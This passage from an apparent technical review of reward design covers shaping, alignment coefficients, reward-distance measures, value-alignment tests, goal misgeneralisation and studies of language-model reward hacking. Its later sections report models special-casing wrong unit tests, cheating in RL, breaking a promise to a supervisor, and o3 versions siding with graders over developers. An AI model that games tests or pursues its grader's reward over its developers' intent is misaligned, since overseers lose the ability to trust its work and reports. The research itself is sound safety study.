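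Designers use shaping because a robot that earns reward only on arrival may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Let $\Phi$ be minus the distance in metres between the coffee robot and the person who asked for coffee, and ignore discounting. The robot then earns a point for each metre of progress and loses one for each metre of retreat. If it starts three metres away, shaping adds 3 to the total reward of every route that reaches the person, so the ranking of those routes stays the same. A designer who rewarded progress but forgot to subtract points for retreat would have created a different reward function, which the robot could maximise by walking to and fro.

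The cancellation depends on a common starting point. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the order of two trajectory distributions for every $\Phi$ only if both have the same distribution of starting states. If one drive begins at home and another on the motorway, some $\Phi$ will reverse their order without changing which policies are optimal.

Rescaling and shaping leave the optimal policies unchanged in every world with the same states and actions. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that any other added term will, for some reward and some world, produce an entirely different set of optimal policies. If the world is fixed, the rewards for an action's possible outcomes can also be changed harmlessly, as long as their average stays the same. Suppose a lift button takes a robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability. A reward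 of 0 for the first floor and 10 for the second has the same average as a reward of 5 for each, so every policy has the same expected return under both. If someone repairs the lift so that it goes to the second floor nine times in ten, the averages become 9 and 5, and the two rewards may have different optimal policies.

### Agreement about what

A proxy reward can agree with the true reward by three natural standards. The weakest is that both have the same optimal policies. A stricter standard is that they rank all trajectories alike, which would rule out the reward that ranks C above B. The strictest is that they rank all policies alike, including stochastic ones. In a deterministic environment with a single starting state, a pair of rewards that meets one standard also meets the weaker ones.

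When outcomes depend on chance, two reward functions can rank every trajectory the same way and still have different optimal policies. Muslimani and colleagues use an example, adapted from earlier work on driving rewards, in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. A reward that gave a crash −100 would rank these three trajectories the same way. But if a car that sets off crashes one time in ten, driving has an expected return of 4 under the first reward and −1 under the second, so the optimal policy is to drive under the first and stay parked under the second. Rewards can also agree about policies but not about trajectories. The two rewards in the lift example rank every policy alike, but only one of them distinguishes a trajectory that ends on the first floor from one that ends on the second.

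This limits what a reward model can learn from people's comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) group together all the possible rewards that would generate the same data from a given source. The data are sufficient for a purpose only if the rewards in each group are interchangeable for that purpose. If people only say which of two trajectories is better, even unlimited data could not separate a crash return of −50 from one of −100. The Bradley-Terry model can separate them in principle, because it treats how often people choose a trajectory as a sign of how strongly they prefer it. But for both returns it predicts that people will choose the parked car over the crashed one almost every time, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the difference.

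### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Asking people about risks as well as single trajectories helps with this problem. Muslimani and colleagues do so in their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories, or of probability distributions over trajectories, with the ranking that a reward gives by expected return. It does not require a true reward, only the person's ranking:

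$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that are tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that are tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal. Shaping does not change the coefficient as long as the members of each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

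In the driving example, the fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-50) = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked under the reward function. A person would probably rather stay parked. If their ranking otherwise matches the one given by the reward function, five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or about 0.67.

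That figure does not show how serious the reward's error is. The only error concerns whether to drive with a one-in-ten risk of a crash, which is presumably what matters most about a driving reward. To correct it, the designer has to lower the return for a crash, $c$, below −90, since only then is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1c$ negative. The coefficient stays at 0.67 from −50 to just above −90, is about 0.91 at exactly −90, where the two options tie, and then becomes 1. A reward of −1 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash also scores 0.67, because its only error is to rank staying parked above a successful drive. The coefficient therefore does not distinguish a reward that makes a car dangerous from one that makes it useless. The method in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* would distinguish them by finding the ratio of successes to crashes at which driving and staying parked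 score the same. For the original reward, this ratio is five to one, but the person's ranking requires it to be more than nine to one.

A coefficient can also be high because the trajectories were poorly chosen, since it is calculated only from the pairs that someone has ranked. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using clearly different kinds of trajectories, and generate theirs with agents partly trained on various rewards. In the small environment they tested, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

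They also tested whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners worked with a four-by-four grid in which an agent has to find food and water, and can eat only when it is not thirsty. The practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions on behalf of a domain expert, whose ranking of 12 trajectories they had seen. Given only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% with the coefficient, and to 95% with the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. Their average workload rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both.

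The test favoured the coefficient in two ways. First, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry, and the researchers judged the trained policies by the same measure, so the coefficient summarised perfectly accurate preferences. Second, the participants did not have to write a reward function.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) reports a harder task, in which eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing craft, to match one of the researchers' preferences between 148 pairs of video clips. Everyone could see the return their current weights gave to each trajectory in the pairs they were shown, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts,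 compared with 20% for the other five, and the six reported 30% less workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant ($p = 0.042$), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Tuning was still laborious, averaging 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

The same paper therefore turns the coefficient into a training objective for reward models. Because a count of matching pairs changes in jumps, as between −50 and −90 above, it gives an algorithm no indication of which way to adjust the weights. *Soft-TAC* replaces the count with a smooth function of the difference in returns,

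$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau^{(1)}) - G(\tau^{(2)}))\big)\big]$$

where $G$ is the return, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the function rises. Since the function levels off, a mislabelled pair can do only limited damage. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, reward models trained this way matched or outperformed models trained with the standard loss, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they captured different driving styles more distinctly. With clean data and very large $\alpha$, the best solutions are exactly the rewards that agree with every comparison in the data. The paper calls such rewards "human-aligned", which is generous, because they may still be wrong about trajectories that nobody compared.

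### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A stronger guarantee would cover every pair of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies and a world, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the true reward and the proxy. If there is no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*, and no increase in its expected return can ever reduce the expected true return. One reward may treat two policies as equal when the other distinguishes them, so an unhackable proxy can be simpler than the true reward.

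In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. The robot can then raise its proxy reward only by cleaning more of those two rooms, which adds at least as much value for the owner as neglecting the kitchen could remove.

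The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. One policy might always clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9, so the proxy reward is higher for the policy the owner values less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected return is then linear in these visit counts:

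$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Each policy can be pictured as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. A linear function rises fastest in one direction, which is the same at every point. Now take a policy that gives every action some probability, so that one can adjust it slightly in any direction that the world allows. If the two rewards rise in different directions, some small adjustment will raise one and lower the other, and the rewards are hackable. There are two exceptions. The rewards may rise in the same direction, in which case they rank all policies alike, or one of them may be flat, in which case it gives every policy the same score. (The paper's abstract mentions only the flat case, but the theorem allows both.)

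The argument requires only a small region in which policies can vary in every direction, so it still applies to policies within some ε of the best proxy return, or to nearly deterministic policies. The same difficulty arose with the driverless fleet, where policies that mixed Carry and Empty reduced the safe margin to almost nothing.

Skalse and colleagues prove that finite sets of policies, by contrast, always allow some unhackable proxy that is neither flat nor equivalent to the true reward, given a mild condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the condition, which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line, because along a line a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat. The paper also shows that if policies may change over time, any two world models that rank policies differently will put at least one pair in opposite orders, unless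 one of the models makes all policies equal. A planner with a perfect reward can therefore still choose the worse policy because its world model is wrong.

Unhackability is too strict a test of alignment. The fleet's second reward gave Empty 0.30 and Park 0.20, although most people would rather have the cars parked than filling the motorways without passengers. That makes the reward hackable, but it was still an aligned objective for small ε because neither policy was close to optimal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a robot rewarded for washing dishes. Its reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but the robot is very unlikely to find that policy in training, and nobody would regard the policy as a danger.

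*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a better definition should exclude proxies unrelated to the true reward, and should say how low the true reward must fall before the result counts as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out the resulting definition, under which a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than a given reference policy. This is much closer to what a developer wants to know, but it makes hackability depend on what one policy does instead of on the whole ranking. Skalse and colleagues' advice also relies on evaluating the policy. They consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment.

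### Distances and regret

A proxy that ranks some policies incorrectly may still be close enough to the true reward. *Regret* is how much true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy, and a useful measure of the distance between two rewards should place an upper bound on regret.

Gleave and colleagues' measure is called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

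$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving $s$, it lowers the average reward for leaving $s$ by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

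Suppose a developer optimises $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the optimal policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ depends on how well the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make. The bound holds in any world with the same states and actions for which such a $K$ exists, including worlds the developer has never tried. But it is very loose. With ten states, four actions, uniform coverage and $\gamma = 0.99$, $K$ could be as high as 400. A distance of 0.01 would then allow a regret of 6,400 times $\|R_A\|_2$, which is more than the regret of any possible policy.

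In the maze experiments, EPIC was more informative than this bound suggests. Policies trained on learned rewards at distances of about 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward itself, while those trained on a reward at a distance of 0.57 did poorly. However, EPIC can miss differences between rewards in places that the measurement data rarely covers. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, which matched the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal. Measured on random movements, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than either of the rewards that worked well, but policies trained on it had an average return of −30.4. When the researchers mixed random movements with an expert's, the measured distance rose to about 0.40. Wider coverage does not fully solve the problem,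 because, as *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) observes, EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate.

The family of measures in *STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, gives up independence from the world in return for stronger guarantees. A STARC measure removes shaping and also the kind of redistribution seen in the lift example, rescales the results to a common size, and then takes the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in that world alike. There is also a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ scores $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

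$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1, R_2)$$

This bound covers any change of policy that the proxy favours, whether or not it reaches the proxy's optimum. It also states the loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst attainable true returns. EPIC's bound is instead relative to the size of the reward, which can be very large even when the choice of policy makes little difference. A further theorem gives a lower limit, so that if the distance is large, some change that the proxy favours does proportionate harm. EPIC has no such guarantee, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure could provide one for all worlds, because regret is always zero in a world where actions have no effect.

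Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC measure. In larger worlds, the distances must be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be badly wrong. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was about 0.9, when the correct distance was 0. The estimates still put the four rewards compared with the true one in the expected order, from equivalent to opposite. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) scales a STARC distance to lie between 0 and 1, and notes that almost all pairs of rewards are then about 0.5 apart. A reward at a distance of 0.3 from the true one may therefore be less similar to it than it sounds.

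These distances also need a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a careful substitute from a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish the 0.05. The more common check measures how often a reward model's rankings match human comparisons that were not used to train it. This predicts the results of training less well, because optimisation leads the policy to outputs unlike those in the test.

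### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) considers how a person can check a robot's alignment with a few questions after the robot has learned its reward or policy. It defines alignment as a property of the policy. A policy is *ε-value aligned* if, from every state, its expected reward under the person's reward function is at most ε below that of the best policy, and exactly aligned if ε = 0.

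To turn this into a test of rewards, they assume that the robot is *rational*, meaning that every action it takes is optimal for some reward $R'$. Let $R$ be the person's reward and $\text{OPT}(R)$ the set of policies that are optimal for it. The robot is exactly aligned if

$$\text{OPT}(R') \subseteq \text{OPT}(R)$$

and the rewards $R'$ that satisfy this condition form the *aligned reward set* of $R$.

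A robot's reward is aligned if every policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the person, but it doesn't have to make all of the person's optimal policies optimal. One of the paper's examples is a grid that represents an island, where the person's reward is 50 for the goal, −1 for each ordinary square and −50 for water. If two dry routes are equally good, a robot whose reward favours one of them is still aligned. A reward of 0 everywhere is not aligned, because it makes wading through the water optimal as well as the dry routes. Checking that a good policy is optimal for the robot's reward is therefore not enough, since bad policies may be optimal too.

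Checking the inclusion does not require solving for the robot's optimal policies. Suppose both rewards are weighted sums of the same $k$ features of a state, such as the colour of a square, and the robot's weights are $w'$. For each state, take an action $a$ that is optimal for the person and an action $b$ that is not. If the robot is aligned whenever it satisfies

$$w' \cdot \big(\Phi^{(s,a)} - \Phi^{(s,b)}\big) > 0$$

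for all such choices, then those inequalities are a sufficient test, and Brown and colleagues prove that they are. Here $\Phi^{(s,a)}$ is the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the person's optimal policy. The strict inequality rules out the reward of 0 everywhere. Many of the inequalities are usually redundant, so the final test can be short, and the person can use it for any robot with the same features.

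The tester can obtain the necessary information through four kinds of question:

- **Reward weights.** If the robot can report $w'$, one question is enough.
- **Rewards of particular states.** The answers for at most $k$ suitable states determine the weights, by solving a set of linear equations.
- **Values.** The robot reports how much reward it expects from a state, or from an action in a state. The difference between the value of an action and the discounted value of what follows gives the reward, so at most $k(d+1)$ questions are needed if an action can lead to at most $d$ states.
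- **Preferences between trajectories.** Each answer gives one inequality on the weights, and the number of random comparisons needed for an accurate test grows only logarithmically.

In the island example, two preference questions are enough to establish that the robot is aligned. Its answers show that it would rather finish at the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

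Asking the robot what it would do does not work as well. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of sampled actions can establish exact alignment if nothing else is known about the policy, because the sample may miss a rare mistake. For example, a robot that chooses correctly 99% of the time in some state has about a 37% chance of answering correctly 100 times in a row. Their action-based tests therefore use heuristics to choose informative states and accept some risk of passing a misaligned robot. If the tester could read the probability of every action, checking each state would be enough in a small world.

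People usually cannot write down their own reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues inferred a person's reward from comparisons and used it to generate an alignment test. With artificial preferences, the best tests classified every reward correctly, and one needed only six questions. A pilot with real human preferences reached 72% accuracy. Brown and colleagues also proved that two specially built test worlds are enough to check approximate alignment across every world with the same states and human reward. This requires a tester who can build any world and read the robot's entire optimal policy in it.

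All these tests assume that the robot is rational. That assumption alone rules out no policy, because every policy is optimal for a reward of 0 everywhere. It is useful only if the reward the tester examines is the one that determines the robot's actions. A robot could answer both island questions correctly and still walk into the water if its answers and its movements came from different processes. The agent that learned to seek red objects would pass any inspection of its training reward.

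EPIC's bound similarly assumes that each policy is optimal for its reward. STARC's bound requires only that the policy score at least as well under the proxy as the policy it is compared with, but a trained policy may not meet even that condition. If the coffee robot's training reward is exactly the true reward, every distance between the two is 0, but a robot that never learned to check the study door still loses 1.25 on an average delivery in the house where the door is sometimes shut.

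## Alignment as a property of the trained policy

The case for judging the policy relies on examples in which a capable system does well in training under a sound reward and later does something nobody wanted. These are more worrying than a robot that has a perfect reward function but still walks up to shut doors, which is only clumsy. Whether the capable system counts as misaligned depends on what it means for a policy to be aligned, and two influential definitions from 2018 differ on this.

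### Behaviour and motive

Leike and colleagues judge a policy by whether its behaviour accords with the user's intentions, so incompetence can count as misalignment. They accept that a better-performing agent might be more aligned simply because it is better at avoiding unsafe states. Leike's later post *What is the alignment problem?* separates incompetence from misalignment. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. A coffee robot that walks up to a shut door because it has no camera is incapable. It is misaligned if it can see that the door is shut and knows another route. The distinction is hard to apply because the tester has to show that the system could have done better. Leike compares this to a customer service representative who doesn't answer a question. The caller can't tell whether the representative doesn't know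 the answer or has orders not to give it.

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defines alignment by the system's motive. An AI system A is aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Suppose A buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano still calls A aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. More knowledge would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

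The apple buyer passes Christiano's test but fails a test of behaviour. The reverse can also happen. A coffee robot might steer round the toddler only because a camera in the study reports collisions. As long as the camera works, the robot behaves exactly as the parents want, but it isn't trying to do what they want.

A policy $\pi(a|o)$ gives the probability of each action given an observation, and does not specify motives. But the robot that fears the camera and the robot that cares about the child have different policies if they would act differently given any observation, such as a camera lying unplugged on the floor. Motive matters in practice because it affects behaviour in untested situations. If two systems would act identically for every possible observation, a difference in their motives would have no effect on what happens.

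Christiano admits that "trying" is imprecise when applied to a machine, but he thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with the objective that training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people are not generally motivated to maximise it. Leike and colleagues took nearly the opposite view in the same year. They said one advantage of learning a separate reward function is that anyone who understands the reward knows what the agent is optimising for, and therefore whether its intentions are aligned.

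### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the common policy-gradient algorithms will probably not produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. A rubbish-collecting robot of this kind would rather press the button that delivers its reward than put rubbish in the bin.

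He starts from what reward does in these algorithms. REINFORCE is the simplest of them. In the version used by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, each trajectory pushes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction below, and the weights move by the average push over a batch of trajectories:

$$\sum_{t} R_{\ge t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

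The gradient at the end is the change in the weights that would most quickly make the action taken more likely. The factor before it, $R_{\ge t}$, is the reward that the trajectory collected from step $t$ onwards. Reward enters only as a multiplier, so the same action contributes twice as much to the update when it is followed by a reward of 2 as when it is followed by a reward of 1. The network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it, and actions it never tries add nothing to the sum.

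The next premise is that the pushes strengthen computations that were already helping to choose actions. While the robot puts rubbish away, its network is presumably processing information about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the update strengthens habits involving those things. Computations about reward can gain influence only if they were also helping to choose actions. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, recommends describing language models similarly, as collections of computations that gain or lose influence over the model's actions through selection.

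This is an empirical claim about neural networks, and Turner has weakened it. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward in policy-gradient training reinforces the computations that preceded it, because the statement is not generally true. In the corrected essay, he says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The gradient favours whatever change to the weights most easily makes the action more likely, which may strengthen a different computation from the one that produced the action.

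Turner then supposes that the robot finds out about the button. A robot that wants rubbish in bins can foresee that pressing the button would make it want to press buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bins, so it leaves the button alone. *Reward Function Design* describes a human parallel. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug even though taking it would be very rewarding, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which in effect edits the reward.

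Certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. Under value iteration, the value of a very rewarding state spreads backwards step by step to every state from which the agent can reach it. If a person learned this way and the most rewarding thing in the world were a drug on another continent, the theorem would guarantee that they eventually travelled there to take it.

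The most common objection is that training still selects for high reward, whatever happens inside the network. Turner accepts this, but points out that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the robot earns reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin scores as well as one that wants reward.

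That answer holds only if reward and rubbish in bins always coincide during training. Suppose a tired supervisor sometimes presses the reward button when the robot has swept the rubbish under a rug. A robot that pursues reward will save time by using the rug, so selection will favour it over one that aims to put rubbish in bins. Real graders make mistakes like this. Turner also allows that training on a wide range of tasks might strengthen reward-directed thinking, since it would be useful in all of them, and says he has not analysed language models that were pretrained before reinforcement learning. Their pretraining text includes a great deal about graders, tests and rewards, so computations about reward may well be present when reinforcement learning begins.

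One of Turner's footnotes is awkward for the argument. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Turner says he isn't sure how pleasure and reward are related, but if they are similar, most people would be reward optimisers by his own test, at least in this case.

Olli Järviniemi reviewed the essay favourably, later withdrew the review, and then reinstated it with a clarification. He still thinks it was worth saying that it is not true by definition that policies pursue reward. But he considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely, citing Claude Sonnet 3.7's cheating on unit tests as an example.

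Turner concludes that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and concentrate on developing good cognition in the network. His premises don't fully support this, because reward scales every update, so a bad reward strengthens bad habits whatever goals the policy ends up with. The premises do support Christiano's warning that nobody can infer a system's motives from its reward function.

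### The right reward and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation, the failure of the maze agent that went to red objects instead of doors, also occurs in real training. In the standard example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but ignored the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous case of the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

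CoinRun rewarded the agent for getting the coin, as intended, and gave it nothing for running past. But in every training level, running right and getting the coin led to the same result.

One might expect that a few such levels would be enough to fix the problem, since an agent that only ran right would then lose reward. Elliott and colleagues give a theoretical reason why training can settle on the wrong policy even then, at least for a time. Their theory describes an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible weight settings and updates on each trajectory it sees. How strongly this learner favours the neighbourhood $U$ of a particular policy depends on a quantity called the free energy, where lower is better:

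$$F_n(U) \approx n\,G_n + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories seen so far, $G_n$ is the policy's estimated regret, and $\lambda$ is the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how complex the policy is for that network. Roughly, a low $\lambda$ means that many nearby weight settings implement almost the same policy. The cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with some regret can therefore beat a complex policy with less regret until the learner has seen about $n^*$ trajectories, where

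$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{extra complexity of the better policy}}{\text{extra regret of the simpler policy}}$$

Suppose the better policy's coefficient is 10 higher and the simpler policy's regret is 0.05 higher per trajectory. The ratio of these differences is 200, and the learner switches to the better policy after about 1,460 trajectories. If the situations in which the two policies differ are ten times rarer, the extra regret falls to 0.005 and the learner switches after about 19,800 trajectories. If training contains no such situations, the extra regret is zero and the learner stays with the simpler policy however much training data it gets. CoinRun is an example of this last case if running right is the simpler policy for the network, which seems plausible.

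Elliott and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, discounted by how long it takes. The cheese is placed at random in a proportion α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. In one run, with the cheese fixed in the corner about a third of the time, training went through three stages. At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. It went straight to the cheese only in the last stage. Regret stayed nearly flat within each stage and dropped sharply between stages, and the policy's estimated complexity rose sharply at each drop.

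A developer who stopped training in the middle stage would have a correct reward function but a mouse that has learned to go to the corner. The experiment is small, though, and the theory is about the idealised learner. The researchers acknowledge that how this learner's preferences relate to ordinary gradient training is still an open question. The estimated complexity also fell gradually during the last stage while the policy hardly changed, so it reflects something about how the network implements a policy as well as what the policy does.

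### Correct labels and more cheating

In CoinRun, the agent failed in levels unlike those it had trained on. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal et al., 2025) reports a failure without such a difference between training and testing. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program can pass the wrong test only by treating that input as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

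The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and said it would not be rewarded otherwise. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and discarded any remaining hacks. An automated judge did most of the filtering, and the researchers caught two or three more hacks by hand. This left 146 honest answers. They then removed the special-casing instruction from the prompt and trained the model on these answers, so that it learned to give them when shown only the problem.

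The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the instruction stayed in place during training, training on the same honest answers made the model hack less.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. Half of the 146 reasoning texts mentioned test cases. In 32% the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in 20% it noted that one of the tests was wrong. In one, the model considers writing a conditional to get around the incorrect expectation, then decides to implement the correct logic first. The answer was honest, but training strengthened the reasoning along with it, and a model that thinks about special-casing more often will presumably do it more often. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked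 a lot. For every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it.

Turner, who mentored the project, regards it as a success for his view of reward, because the outcome depended on why the model gave its answers as well as on the answers themselves. The evidence supports a narrower claim. The researchers trained by imitation of selected answers, which resembles a single round of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for honest answers and 0 for hacks. They did not train on the answers without the reasoning, which several commenters suggested as the obvious way to confirm the explanation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, nobody swaps the prompts, and Azarbal and colleagues say this effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. The experiment is still a clear example of how labels that were correct for every training answer can produce a policy that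 does worse by the same standard.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), models that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in situations unrelated to the original tasks. The researchers then kept the reward the same and changed only the framing of the training prompts, so that they allowed cheating. This technique, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable generalisation.

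If the same rewards for the same cheats produce a more aligned model under one framing and a less aligned one under another, the reward function cannot account for the difference. A defender of the reward-level view could answer that the framing changed what people wanted. A cheat the user has permitted is no longer a violation, so the new prompts brought human evaluation closer to the reward. That seems right, and it fits the earlier finding that an aligned objective is a relation between a reward, a world and a human standard. But it doesn't explain why the less aligned model generalised from cheating on code to misbehaviour elsewhere. The reward did not reinforce that misbehaviour, so the explanation has to include how the network interpreted its own cheating.

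Azarbal describes *recontextualization*, a method that uses the same kind of effect deliberately. It generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model to give those answers under prompts that tolerate misbehaviour. This reverses the experiment with the wrong test cases, so that the model carries over careful reasoning instead of suspicious reasoning.

### Models that side with their grader

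Turner's rubbish robot had never thought about its button, but Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, asked whether language models take into account their graders, the processes that score their outputs. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This condition is weaker than Turner's, since a reward-seeker needn't have a general preference for reward over the task.

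A model that seeks the grader's reward and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. The difference in behaviour between the copies measures reward-seeking. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

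They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, and it can complete the work only by breaking that promise.

| Saved version of o3 | Promise broken, documents say grader rewards completion | Promise broken, documents say grader rewards honesty | Difference |
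|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second set of tests used preferences with no moral content, such as double quotation marks or a particular way of writing loops. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose during the run. When the documents gave two other parties conflicting preferences, such as users and developers, its tendency to side with one of them changed comparatively little. The increase therefore seems specific to graders rather than a general readiness to act on whatever the documents contain. In another experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

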